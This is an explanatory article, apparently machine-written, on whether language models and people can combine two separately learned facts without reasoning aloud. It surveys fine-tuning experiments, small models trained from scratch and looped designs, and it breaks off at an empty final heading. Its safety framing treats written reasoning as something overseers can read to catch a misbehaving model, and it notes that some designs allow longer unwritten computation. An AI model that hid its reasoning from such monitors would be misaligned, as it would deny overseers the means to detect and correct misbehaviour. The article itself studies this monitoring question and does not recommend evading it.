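# Combining separately learned facts without reasoning aloud, in language models and in people

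## What it means to combine two facts silently

Combining two facts silently means reaching a conclusion that requires both without stating the step that connects them. People often seem to do this with things they have read or heard on separate occasions. Researchers have tested whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it too, using questions that require combining facts in almost the same way.

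Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on invented facts, including "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. The first item is Russ and the answer is Showing. The item that the two facts share is Hay, called the bridge entity, which the question does not name. Varga and Manns (2021), in *Delta-modulated cortical alpha oscillations support new knowledge generation through memory integration*, had people read "Apple seeds are called pips" and "Cyanide is found in pips", a few sentences apart, and later complete a sentence about what apple seeds contain. Apple seeds are the first item, pips the bridge entity and cyanide the answer. Questions like these are two-hop questions, whereas "Who is Russ married to?" takes one hop. The bridge can also be a year, such as 1989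 when Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, asks who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year that Taylor Swift was born.

Psychologists use such tasks to study memory integration, which is how memory links separate experiences that share an element. AI safety researchers are mostly interested in what models cannot do silently. If a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed at a task, someone can read that reasoning and may catch the model misbehaving, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025).

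### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It converts the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer below. Llama 3 8B, one of the models that Balesni and colleagues used, has 32 layers. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again.

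The arithmetic depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights, which the model acquires through training. The model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more probable. This long first round is called pretraining. Fine-tuning then continues the process on a smaller set of texts. Balesni and colleagues used fine-tuning to teach models about Russ and Hay.

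After such training, the model has weights that make "Hay" a likely continuation of "Russ is married to", but it doesn't store the sentence itself. A fact in the prompt, by contrast, is text that the model processes along with the question. When both facts are in the prompt, attention, the part of a layer that lets one position in the text draw on others, can reach them in the same pass without retrieving either from the weights.

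Putting the facts in the prompt makes them easier to combine, but models can still fail. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with a prompt that gave three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that required following one of those links. Most of the models did no better than guessing among the three years, even with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text. Only the largest models built on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current large models, did better. They were right about 50% of the time, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

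When the facts are in the weights, a model that answers immediately has to find both within one forward pass. A forward pass has enough sequential steps for this. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on the number of simple operations that must happen one after another between one token and the next in Google's Gemma 3 models. The bound is 4,490 for the smallest model examined and 11,662 for the largest, which has about 27 times as many weights.

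The model has to identify Hay before it can look up where Hay was born, so it needs to reach the marriage before the birthplace. Suppose the weights that encode the marriage are in the 20th layer and those that encode the birthplace are in the 10th. By the time the model identifies Hay, it has already passed the 10th layer and can't go back within the same pass. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time. Bad ordering alone should therefore leave accuracy near 50%, or higher if the weights hold some facts in more than one place.

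A chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, avoids this problem. Once the model has written "Russ is married to Hay", "Hay" is part of the text, so the next pass can use it from the bottom layer up. Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory. In a Transformer, it is the only way for information from later layers to get back to earlier ones.

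How much a model can do without writing out its reasoning depends on its design. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that in models with public weights, the length of the unwritten computation, or its depth, depends mostly on the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some newer designs, which feed internal states back into the model instead of words, could take far more unwritten steps.

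All of this concerns reasoning done after the question is asked. Evans allows that the reasoning may happen during training instead. If training on the two facts had already linked Russ to Showing, the model would need only one lookup to answer, and the order of the layers would hardly matter. Similarly, readers may connect apple seeds with cyanide when they read the second fact, or only when someone asks.

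### Three senses of "silent"

Combining two facts "silently" can mean that nobody hears or reads the intermediate step, that no inner speech carries it, or that the person is not aware of having inferred anything. A person who says nothing aloud may still be using inner speech, and she may know that she has drawn a conclusion even if she used none.

The apple-seed experiment ensures only the first of these. Varga and Manns gave people unlimited time to answer and did nothing to stop them from thinking "apple seeds are pips, and pips have cyanide in them" before speaking. To prevent inner speech, an experimenter has to keep it busy, for instance by having people repeat a word aloud, or leave too little time for it. Awareness is harder to prevent, because experimenters can try to hide the connection but still have to find out whether people noticed it, usually by asking afterwards.

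Zhang, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *Neural substrates of knowledge integration*, gave participants the same kind of task and then a questionnaire about whether they had noticed any association between the facts. Those who had noticed scored 16.30 out of 30 on average and the others 11.48, so people who reported no awareness still answered more than a third of the questions correctly, on average. It would be wrong to call those answers unconscious inferences, though, because the questionnaire covered the facts in general and not any single answer. Someone who never noticed that the facts came in pairs may still remember exactly how she got from apple seeds to cyanide. In a second experiment, the same yes-or-no measure did not reliably predict scores, but a graded rating predicted them weakly.

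The condition is stricter for models that answer at once. Such a model writes no tokens before its answer, so it has neither written steps nor a chain of thought hidden from the user, which is the nearest thing it could have to inner speech. It gets one forward pass for the first token of its answer. Longer answers give it more passes, which is one reason to prefer short ones. Balesni and colleagues chose names of people and cities that are single tokens for Llama 3, and they checked that a correct response did not also contain the bridge entity. They left reasoning models out of their tests on real-world facts because developers train these models to think at length in writing before they answer, and it is not always possible to suppress that writing. None of this shows whether a model could be aware of an inference.

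Comparing people's scores directly with models' scores is unfair. A person who thinks quietly for half a minute before answering is more like a model that writes out its reasoning and hides it than one that must answer in a single pass. If people score higher, the extra time and inner speech may fully explain the difference.

### Chaining two facts and inferring a hidden one

Chaining requires both facts, and together they are enough to give the answer. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* tests a minimal version of this, in which the model sees a < b and b < c only in training and is then asked how a and c compare. Across several tests of this general kind, the models mostly did better than chance but did not reason consistently.

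Other conclusions rest on many examples. A year's receipts from one shop might each show a price before tax and a total. No receipt states the tax rate, but someone could infer it from the whole set. Losing one receipt would not change the conclusion, there is no bridge entity, and the conclusion could still be wrong about goods that the person never bought. Inductive out-of-context reasoning is a model's inference of an unstated fact from examples that are scattered across its training documents and absent from the prompt. Evans uses the wider term, out-of-context reasoning, for chaining as well. It applies whenever a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning and that reasoning does not appear in the text before it.

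A learner could be good at chaining two facts but poor at inferring a hidden rule, or the reverse. Chaining facts when a question is asked takes two lookups in the right order. A hidden rule may instead build up during training, as many examples push the weights in the same direction, so it is already available when the question is asked.

### What a fair test needs

A model asked to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may well answer "Yoko Ono". It may have combined the fact that John Lennon performed the song with the fact that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Or it may have seen the song and Yoko Ono's name together in so many texts that it associates them directly, without using Lennon. That would be a shortcut, which reaches the right answer without combining the facts.

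The first precaution is to make sure that the learner has never seen the two facts together. For models, this means inventing facts and putting them in separate training documents. In their work with people, Varga and Manns placed two to four other facts between the two facts in each pair and never told participants that any of the facts could be combined. But their facts were real, so participants may have already read some of them elsewhere. In two experiments by Zhang and colleagues, participants said they had already known about 27% and 21% of the facts.

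People and models can also answer some questions without combining the two facts. Balesni and colleagues tested their real-world questions by leaving out the first item or the first relation, and discarded any that a model could still answer. Varga and Manns dropped one of the thirty pairs in the human materials because a comparable check showed that people did equally well on it whether or not they had read both facts.

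The person or model must also know both facts, meaning they can answer the one-hop question about each. In *Integrating across memory episodes*, for example, Shing, Finke and colleagues (2019) tested people on the pairs they had learned directly as well as on the inferred ones. Without a test of the direct pairs, a forgotten fact looks like a failure to combine. If a model knows each fact 80% of the time, and knowing one is independent of knowing the other, it knows both for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of two-hop questions. If it answers 48 out of 100 such questions correctly, none by a lucky guess, it combined the facts in 48 of 64 cases, or 75%. A second model that knows each fact 95% of the time knows both for about 90 questions, so the same score means it combined them in about 53% of cases.

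The assumption of independence matters. If the first model tends to know both facts about a famous person and neither about an obscure one, the share of questions with both facts known could be as high as 80%. If it tends to know only one of the two, the share could be as low as 60%. It is safer to check both facts for every question and score only the questions where the model knows both, as Balesni and colleagues did with real-world facts. The questions it still gets wrong make up the compositionality gap, a term from Press and colleagues that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses for cases where a model fails a two-hop question but answers the single-hop ones correctly.

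Averages can still give a rough estimate of how often a model combines two facts it knows. In one experiment by Balesni and colleagues, the first fact was fictional and the second came from pretraining. Accuracy was above 99% on the first fact, about 65% on the second and roughly 20% on the two-hop questions. The model probably had both facts in about 64% of cases, and 20% is about three in ten of those.

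Lucky guesses need a correction of their own. Let *k* be the share of questions for which both facts are known, *p* the share of those in which the model combines them, and *c* the chance of guessing right. If the model guesses whenever it does not combine, its expected accuracy is

*A* = *kp* + (1 − *kp*)*c*.

With three possible answers, as in the birth-year task, *c* is one third. At *k* = 0.64, a model that never combines facts scores 33%, and one that combines them whenever it can scores 76%. The 48% score that looked respectable earlier corresponds to a *p* of about 0.34. When a person completes a sentence freely, there are no options to count, so chance has to be estimated from the score of people who have not read both facts.

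## Language models taught two fictional facts in separate documents

Balesni and colleagues first released their experiments in 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*. The revised version has a milder title and reports mixed results. Models failed completely to combine two fictional facts from separate documents, but they had some success when both facts were in the same document or when one fact was real.

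The complete failure came from an experiment with 693 invented triplets, each made up of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. The researchers wrote two one-hop questions for each triplet, one about the marriage and one about the birthplace. For 450 of the triplets, the training data also contained the two-hop question, once with an answer that named the spouse before the city and once with the city alone. For the other 243, the models saw only the one-hop questions in training, and the researchers then tested them on the two-hop questions.

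The 450 demonstrated triplets gave the models practice in going straight from a person to a spouse's birthplace, because a model might otherwise fail only for lack of practice. A model could learn a general way of doing this from the triplets or just memorise 450 cities, so only the results for the held-out people can show whether it learned the general way. Each question and answer appeared in 30 wordings so that the models would learn the fact rather than one particular sentence. This makes (450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

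The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All four models learned the single facts, and they did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could first write out who the spouse was. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was at chance, which was close to zero because there were so many possible cities.

Accuracy alone could hide partial learning. If training had moved Showing from two-hundredth to third place among the likely answers about Russ's spouse, the model would have learned something and still scored zero. So the researchers also measured the loss, which training reduces. For a one-token answer, the loss is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gives the right token. They compared the loss on the true answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. Even a weak link between Russ and Showing should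 have made the loss lower on the true answers, but the two losses were nearly identical throughout training. They could make this comparison only for Llama and Qwen, whose weights are public.

The practice examples did not improve immediate answers either. In Llama, these stayed at chance whether the training data contained all the two-hop examples, only those without written steps, or none. Removing the examples with written steps made the model's written reasoning much worse, so the model did learn from them.

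Later work has found similar results. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models recalled single facts almost perfectly but did no better than chance on two-hop questions about held-out people, even after fine-tuning on two-hop questions about others. When the pretraining text combined the facts about some people, two-hop accuracy for those people reached 71% at best, but accuracy for everyone else did not improve. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) left facts out of particular positions in its training questions. A model answering without reasoning aloud could use a fact as the first or second step only if the fact had appeared in that position in a two-hop training question. Hay's birthplace never appeared that way, because Hay belonged to a held-out triplet.

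### Two attempts to repair the failure

One possible cause is that the layers store the facts in the wrong order. When a model learns where Hay was born, nothing in the example indicates that anyone will ask about Russ, so training doesn't particularly favor storing the marriage in a lower layer than the birthplace. But a random arrangement would still allow 50% accuracy, and the models scored far below that, so bad ordering can't be the whole explanation.

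To test whether models fail two-hop questions partly because they store the facts in the wrong order across their layers, Balesni and colleagues forced the facts into the right order in Llama 3 8B. They taught it the marriages while updating only layers 0 to 12, then the birthplaces while updating only layers 12 to 24, and then the two-hop examples while updating every layer. They ran this sequence twice so that the later stages would not erase what the model had learned in the earlier ones. For comparison, they ran the same stages while updating every layer throughout. The layer-by-layer training slightly lowered the loss on held-out two-hop questions, but the loss stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model less accurate on single facts and in written reasoning.

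The argument about layers assumes that the model performs two separate lookups. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats this as an open question, because a model might instead encode the combined relation, "birthplace of the spouse of", as a single step.

The other attempt was to push the model towards finding the bridge entity. Ordinary training rewards the right city and is indifferent to how the model gets there, so memorising the answer works as well as finding the spouse. The researchers therefore added a second term to the loss:

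*L* = *L*(answer) + *c* · *L*(bridge).

The bridge term applied to the output of layer 10, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "Russ's spouse". One version rewarded that output for producing "Hay" when run through the model's final step for choosing a token. The other rewarded it for resembling the list of numbers the model uses for "Hay" as an input word.

Neither version improved the immediate answers. The bridge term fell to zero on the training questions, so the model learned to produce the right spouse in layer 10 for people whose two-hop questions it had practised. For held-out people, it did hardly better than chance. This result is hard to interpret because the intervention was meant to test what happens once a model has found the bridge, and the model had not found it for the held-out people. The researchers also point out that their term rewards the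 model for finding the spouse but not for using the spouse to look up a city.

### Facts in one document or one prompt

The models did better, with two-hop accuracy above zero, when the two facts appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. In the first version of the experiment, Llama 3 8B was trained on documents that each gave the marriage first and then the birthplace. The order matters because models that learn "A is B" often can't infer "B is A", a problem known as the reversal curse. In the second version, the researchers did no fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt, along with ten other triplets in random order.

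The shared-document version may not involve any combining, because a model that sees Russ and Showing in the same document can link them directly without using Hay. Balesni and colleagues suggest that this direct link may be why the setting is easier. They also tried putting other text between the two facts. Details about the same couple, such as their heights and their shared love of climbing, hardly affected accuracy. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy but left it above chance, and facts about ten other couples lowered it to chance. Even with ten couples, the loss was lower for the correct answers than for shuffled ones.

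A reader objected that these results would look the same if the model had only learned which names and cities belong to the same document. With three other couples in the document, such a model would choose among four cities instead of hundreds, so its accuracy and loss would both beat chance without any reasoning about marriages. The right comparison is with a model that picks a city from the document at random. One author agreed, wished they had made this comparison, and sympathized with the view that success with a shared document doesn't count as true reasoning.

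The same reader reran the version with three other couples using a different random seed and got about 25%, compared with the original average of about 5%. This made the reader more confident that the model was combining the facts, but choosing at random among the document's four cities would also give 25%. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how often the model's wrong answers were cities from the same document, because a model that has learned only which cities appear in the document should give each of the four about equally often.

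The prompt version needs a similar correction, because a model that picks a city at random from the eleven triplets in the prompt is right 9% of the time. Models also often fail when the facts are in the prompt. The birth-year questions in *Physics of Language Models* remained too hard for nearly all of the models when the researchers changed the wording, the answer format and the subject of the questions.

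### One fictional fact and one real one

The strongest evidence that models can combine separate facts without reasoning aloud comes from an experiment that paired fictional facts with real ones. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small datasets, each linking around 20 fictional people to real things. In one, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these links alone, so it had to rely on pretraining for the real facts, such as that Martin Odersky created Scala. They then asked two-hop questions, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. Without writing any steps, the model answered roughly 20% of them correctly, although it knew nearly all of the fictional facts and about two thirds of the real ones.

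Nadia does not exist, so no pretraining text can connect her with Odersky, and he never appears in the fine-tuning data. The loss was also well below the loss for shuffled answers, which would not happen if the model were only naming creators of programming languages at random. To do better than guessing on these questions, the model has to connect Nadia with Odersky through Scala, either during training or when it answers. So models of this kind can, at least sometimes, combine separately learned facts without writing out their reasoning.

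However, the 20% overstates how often this happens. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reran the benchmark with 1,380 questions and also tested the models before they learned about the fictional people. Llama 3 8B was already right 8% of the time, presumably because some answers are easy to guess, and fine-tuning raised this to 17%. Qwen 2.5 7B went from 9% to 11%. When the question named the real entity, Llama answered 67% correctly and Qwen 66%. With the scores before training as the guessing rate *c* and the scores when the entity was named as *k*, the formula for lucky guesses gives *p* ≈ 0.15 for Llama and 0.03 for Qwen. On this estimate, Llama combined the facts in about one of every seven cases where it could have, and Qwen almost never did. The estimate is rough because fine-tuning might change how well a model guesses.

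Accuracy also varied widely with the kind of entity and the kind of answer. The researchers could not explain why one real fact made such a difference. In preliminary runs, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not account for it.

### A new fact as the second step

In the mixed experiment, the fictional fact always came first. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) also put it second in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, whose design Balesni and colleagues adapted. They mainly used OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, with 20 invented people and 20 real cities. In one dataset, the model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and was tested on whether it would continue "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese". In the other, it learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John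 Doe and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

Feng and colleagues ranked the 20 possible answers by the probability the model gave them and counted how many came ahead of the right one. A perfect model would have a mean rank of 0, and one that guesses at random would average about 9.5. After fine-tuning, the mean rank was 0.00 when the new fact was the first step and 1.80 when it was the second. This suggests that a new fact can be used as either step, at least in this model.

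These scores are much higher than 20%, but they come from an easier test. The model chose from 20 answers, all the questions followed the same pattern, and the researchers used the learning rates at which the effect was most reliable. At a somewhat higher rate, the model learned the facts just as well but did considerably worse on their implications. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, the effect was weaker and more sensitive to choices such as the learning rate. These models also had more trouble when the new fact came second.

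The same study gives the clearest support for the layer-order argument. Freezing some layers during fine-tuning forced new facts into the others. With the first 24 layers frozen, the mean rank worsened from 0.00 to 6.50 when the new fact was the first step but improved from 1.80 to 0.50 when it was the second. Freezing the last 8 layers instead gave mean ranks of 0.10 when the new fact was the first step and 6.60 when it was the second. The model recalled the new facts perfectly in every case. It therefore had trouble using a fact as the first step when the fact was stored in later layers, or as the second step when it was stored in earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads a fact over both regions, which may be why forcing the right order did so little for the fictional couples.

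Feng and colleagues also suspected that a model learns to use facts this way when its training text contains a consequence of a fact it has already learned, because it can then predict the text better by drawing on the stored fact. To test this, they assigned an animal to each city and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They taught OLMo-7b both kinds of statement about 80 people, and afterwards only the first kind about 20 new people. If the model had learned the facts before their consequences, or the two mixed together, it could usually infer the new people's animals. If it had learned the consequences first, it did much worse, although it recalled the original 80 people's facts and animals equally well.

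### Why a real bridge might help

In all of these successes with separately learned facts, the model knew the bridge, such as Scala or Tokyo, from pretraining. In the complete failure, the bridge was an invented person. Success may therefore depend on whether the model already knows the bridge, rather than on whether it learned one of the facts in pretraining. The two usually occur together, since a model that has learned a real fact about Tokyo also knows Tokyo.

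Balesni and colleagues offer a hypothesis that fits this. Learning that Russ is married to Hay adjusts a model's weights to produce "Hay" as output, while learning where Hay was born adjusts them to respond to "Hay" as input. In a two-hop question, the result of the first lookup has to serve as the input to the second, but the internal numbers that lead a model to write "Hay" may be quite different from those it has after reading "Hay". A written chain of thought would also avoid this mismatch.

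The authors have said that they have no good explanation for why real entities would escape this problem. One suggestion is that pretraining mentions Tokyo in thousands of facts, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the subject, which encourages the model to represent it the same way in all of them. Hay occurs in only two facts, once as the answer and once as the subject. In small models trained from scratch, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* traces the failure to upper layers that never learn to do the second lookup.

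Shi tested the mismatch in models that had learned a new fact about a real bridge. For example, a model fine-tuned on the statement that a woman is now a citizen of Japan will name her country correctly but often get its head of state wrong. Shi took the model's internal numbers for the phrase describing her country, at a middle layer, and replaced them with the original model's numbers for the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 55%. That is slightly better than the untouched model did with facts it already knew. Using numbers for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. The second lookup was evidently still working but lacked a usable version of the bridge.

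Shi then trained models to produce those numbers themselves. With this training, Llama reached 49% on the mixed benchmark and Qwen reached 41%. The two bridge terms that Balesni and colleagues tried, applied at the same position and layer, gave no more than 22% and 20%. So supervising the bridge can help a good deal if the target is the model's state after reading the entity, rather than the word it should write.

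All of this still depends on the model already being able to read the bridge well when training starts. It can do this for Japan, but presumably not for an invented spouse. The decisive experiment would be to teach a model many pairs of new facts around real bridges, such as who lives in Tokyo and who is now its mayor, and then ask who is mayor of the city where a given resident lives. Some of Shi's questions do involve two changed facts, but the model trained on one case at a time and the answer was a word it had just learned to say, so it could succeed without combining the facts.

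Knowing the bridge may not be enough either. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can recall but not build on in a given task. The best predictor of whether a fact would be active, better than recall, was whether a simple linear calculation could read it from the model's internal numbers before fine-tuning. The study is about probable inferences, such as guessing someone's native language from the country where she grew up. If two-hop questions work similarly, this could be one reason accuracy in the mixed experiment varied so much between categories.

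### Newer models

The models in these experiments are old. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and the others were small even then. Shi used the same Llama and Qwen models for the mixed benchmark, but ran a similar test, with one changed fact about a real person or thing, on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. After ordinary fine-tuning, they answered 30% and 38% of these questions correctly, compared with 52% and 61% for chains of facts they already knew. Qwen2.5-7B scored 30% and 54%, so doubling the size raised both scores a little.

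Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the all-fictional experiment on a 2026 frontier model. GPT-4o failed as completely as Llama 3 8B, which suggests that a more capable model would not automatically succeed. But GPT-4o also did worse than GPT-4o-mini when allowed to write out its steps, and Balesni and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have taught it the new facts poorly. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about larger models. Frontier models score better on real facts, but those scores are hard to compare with GPT-4o's result because the models may have read the answers during training.

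## Small models trained from scratch: why the second fact is not reached

Researchers who fine-tune a model like GPT-4o can't check everything in its pretraining data. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on facts about invented worlds. They choose the facts, how often each one appears, and whether it ever appears combined with another. When a model answers a two-hop question correctly, they know whether the answer was in its training data. If it fails, they can add or remove one kind of training example and see what changes.

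Most of this work follows a design that Wang, Yue and colleagues introduced in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). The design has 2,000 entities, each with 20 randomly chosen relations to other entities, which makes 40,000 facts. Every entity and relation is a single token, so a two-hop question is a sequence of three tokens, as if the model read "Russ, spouse, birthplace" and had to continue with "Showing". The training data contains every fact on its own, along with answered two-hop questions that draw on only 95% of the facts. Below, "practised" facts are the 95% that the model has seen in combination, and "unpractised" facts are the other 5%.

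Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer model built like GPT-2. After about 14,000 training steps, it had learned over 99% of the training examples but had never correctly answered more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions about practised facts. With further training, accuracy on the new questions rose to nearly 100%, though this took around 50 times as many steps as learning the training examples. Researchers call this delayed learning grokking. On questions that combined two unpractised facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

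Judging from its internal numbers, the model at first mostly memorised the answer to each two-hop question separately, then began to chain, with the lower layers retrieving the equivalent of Hay and the upper layers retrieving Hay's birthplace. Memorising requires a separate entry for every question, whereas chaining requires storing each fact at most twice, and training slightly favours solutions that need less storage. The model switched sooner when there were more two-hop questions per fact. With 18 questions per fact, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished learning the training data.

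Chaining works only if the upper layers have their own copy of the birthplace. Training favors storing a copy there only when the birthplace has been the second fact in some two-hop question. This extends the layer-order argument by explaining why the second copy is missing.

The same model did much better at comparisons, such as which of two people is older, which also require two facts. After long training, it could compare people whose ages it had not practised comparing. It looked up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compared them in higher layers, so it didn't need a second copy of the facts. Ordinary models can therefore combine facts they have never seen combined, but they have trouble when one lookup depends on the result of the other.

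In a harder version, Wang and colleagues withheld some entities' values and gave the model only comparisons between these entities and others whose values it had seen. The model then compared pairs of entities whose values had been withheld with 99.3% accuracy, where guessing would give about 33%. It had inferred most of the missing values during training.

### Which of the two facts needs practice

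Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the two positions separately. Their model eventually answered questions with an unpractised first fact if the second was practised, but never learned to answer those with an unpractised second fact.

Practice using a fact as the first step did not teach the model to use it as the second step either. Suppose Hay is Russ's spouse, and the training questions ask where Hay's boss was born but never who the boss of Russ's spouse is. The model has then used the fact about Hay's boss only as a first step. When Ye and colleagues removed facts from the second position in this way, the model failed on new questions that needed them as second steps, although it could still use them as first steps. The more often a fact had appeared second, the earlier in training the model learned to answer new questions with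 it.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeated the test with an eight-layer model trained for 3.5 million steps, then looked for the cause. By the fifth layer, the model's internal numbers at the word "spouse" represent Hay. The researchers replaced these numbers with those the model produces for Hay in another context, such as when it reads "Ann, colleague" and Ann's colleague is also Hay. If the model represents Hay consistently across contexts, it should still answer "Showing".

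Early in training, this swap usually led to a wrong answer. Swaps from practised facts began to work at about the time the model learned to answer new questions about them. Swaps from unpractised facts began to work later, as the model learned to handle an unpractised first fact. Replacing the numbers with random noise lowered accuracy, which confirms that the model was using them.

So the model does reach Hay, and the failure must come afterwards. But being able to read the bridge entity from a model's internal numbers does not show that the model can use it. Ye and colleagues could already read it in 92% of cases involving practised facts while their model was still memorising.

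*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* begins its explanation with how the model learns a single fact. Given "Hay, birthplace", the lower layers find the birthplace, Showing, by layer 5. The upper layers only have to turn it into the right output token and never have to look up where Hay was born. In a two-hop question, the lower layers first have to find Hay, which leaves the upper layers to look up the birthplace.

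Two results support this. For single facts, a simple linear calculation could predict the model's final state almost perfectly from its state at layer 5, as expected if little computation remained, but it was much less accurate for two-hop questions. The researchers also blocked attention in layers 6 to 8 so that the position of "birthplace" could no longer use information from the preceding token. This barely affected single facts but reduced two-hop accuracy to almost zero.

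They then trained the upper layers to do the missing lookup. They gave those layers the unpractised facts, encoded as the internal numbers that arise during two-hop questions, but never showed the model a two-hop question that used those facts. After only 7,750 more training steps, accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question the model had failed.

Balesni and colleagues forced made-up birthplaces into Llama's upper layers, but only by having the model read the word "Hay". That may be why forcing them there helped so little.

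### Running the same layers twice

A looped model does not need a second copy because it uses the same layers more than once. The version in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* runs the input through half the usual number of layers, then runs the result through the same layers again. The weights that hold Hay's birthplace are available on the second pass, when the model has already identified Hay. Some theories of human memory include a similar loop, in which a retrieved item becomes the cue for the next retrieval.

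For this to work, the model's internal representation of Hay after the first pass has to be similar to its representation of "Hay" as an input word. Sharing the weights encourages this. The similarity between the bridge entity after the first pass and the same entity as an input word was 0.68 in the looped model and 0.35 at the same layer of the ordinary one, where 1 means that the two sets of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated.

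The table gives two-hop accuracy for the ordinary model and four looped ones. The last two columns are for natural-language questions built from Wikidata5M, a large collection of real facts. The models tested on these questions were also small and trained from scratch.

| Practised facts in the question | Ordinary model, invented facts | Looped GPT-style, invented facts | Looped Llama-style, invented facts | Looped GPT-style, real facts | Looped Llama-style, real facts |
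|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | about 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Second only | over 80% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| First only | near 0 | 97% | 83% | 79% | 74% |
| Neither | near 0 | 84% | 54% | 66% | 62% |

The gains are large but depend on the number of layers. When neither fact had been practised, an eight-layer looped model reached only about 60% and a four-layer one about 10%. The 84% in the table probably comes from a deeper model.

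Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found the same contrast independently. Their looped model ran four layers twice, which takes as much computation as running eight layers once. It learned to combine unpractised facts, while an ordinary eight-layer model's accuracy stayed at zero however long they trained it. The looped model had only half as many layers of weights, so extra storage can't explain its success. In other experiments, running a looped model for more passes let it answer questions with more hops than any it had seen in training. Too many passes made its answers worse, which limited how many hops it could handle.

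Looping does not make every new fact immediately usable, though. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to shared-layer models that had already learned to chain facts. The models could immediately use a new fact as the first step. When the new fact was the second step, they found the right bridge entity but could not complete the chain unless they received another long round of training or many more examples that combined the new facts.

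This is puzzling, because the shared layers that hold a new fact run again on the second pass. Perhaps the bridge entity from the first pass still differs too much from the input word to trigger a recently learned fact. He and colleagues conclude that the chaining route forms early in training, from the practised facts, and that long training then gradually connects other facts to it. When they gave every unpractised fact some practice in both positions, the model needed about 300,000 steps instead of a million.

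### Practice in ordinary sentences

An invented world of single-token facts is very unlike the text that large models are trained on. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* came somewhat closer by using English biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, plus a friend and an enemy. A typical two-hop question asked when someone's friend was born.

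The researchers divided the people into two groups. Everyone had an ordinary biography, but only the first group also appeared in text that combined facts about two people. No one had a friend or enemy in the other group, so facts about the second group never appeared in combined text. When trained without any combined text, the models recalled 97% of single facts but answered about 1% of two-hop questions.

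The study tried nine formats for the extra training text. Some used sentences and others used bare triples of subject, relation and object. One format only restated single facts as triples. The two-hop text either named the bridge entity or left it out. For people in the exposed group, text that always named the bridge did not help, and two-hop accuracy was 2%. Text that left it out raised accuracy to 54% with sentences and 71% with triples, and a mixture of all the two-hop formats raised it to 76%. For the held-out people, accuracy was 1–2% under every format.

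Some of these comparisons don't isolate the ability to combine facts. In the GPT-2 model trained on triples without the bridge, recall of single facts about the held-out people fell to 40%, so the model often lacked the facts it was supposed to combine. A Llama-style model trained on the same text gives a better test because it recalled 99% of single facts about the held-out people. It still answered only 1% of their two-hop questions, compared with 77% for the exposed group.

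It is also unclear whether the 76% came from combining facts. The model had not seen the test questions in fine-tuning, but its pretraining text had already combined facts about the same people and may have contained the answers. The paper suggests that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way to chain facts. If so, the exposed group's results are weaker evidence of silent combination than the results for the practised facts in Wang and colleagues' world, where the test questions were absent from all the training data.

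### What silent chaining costs

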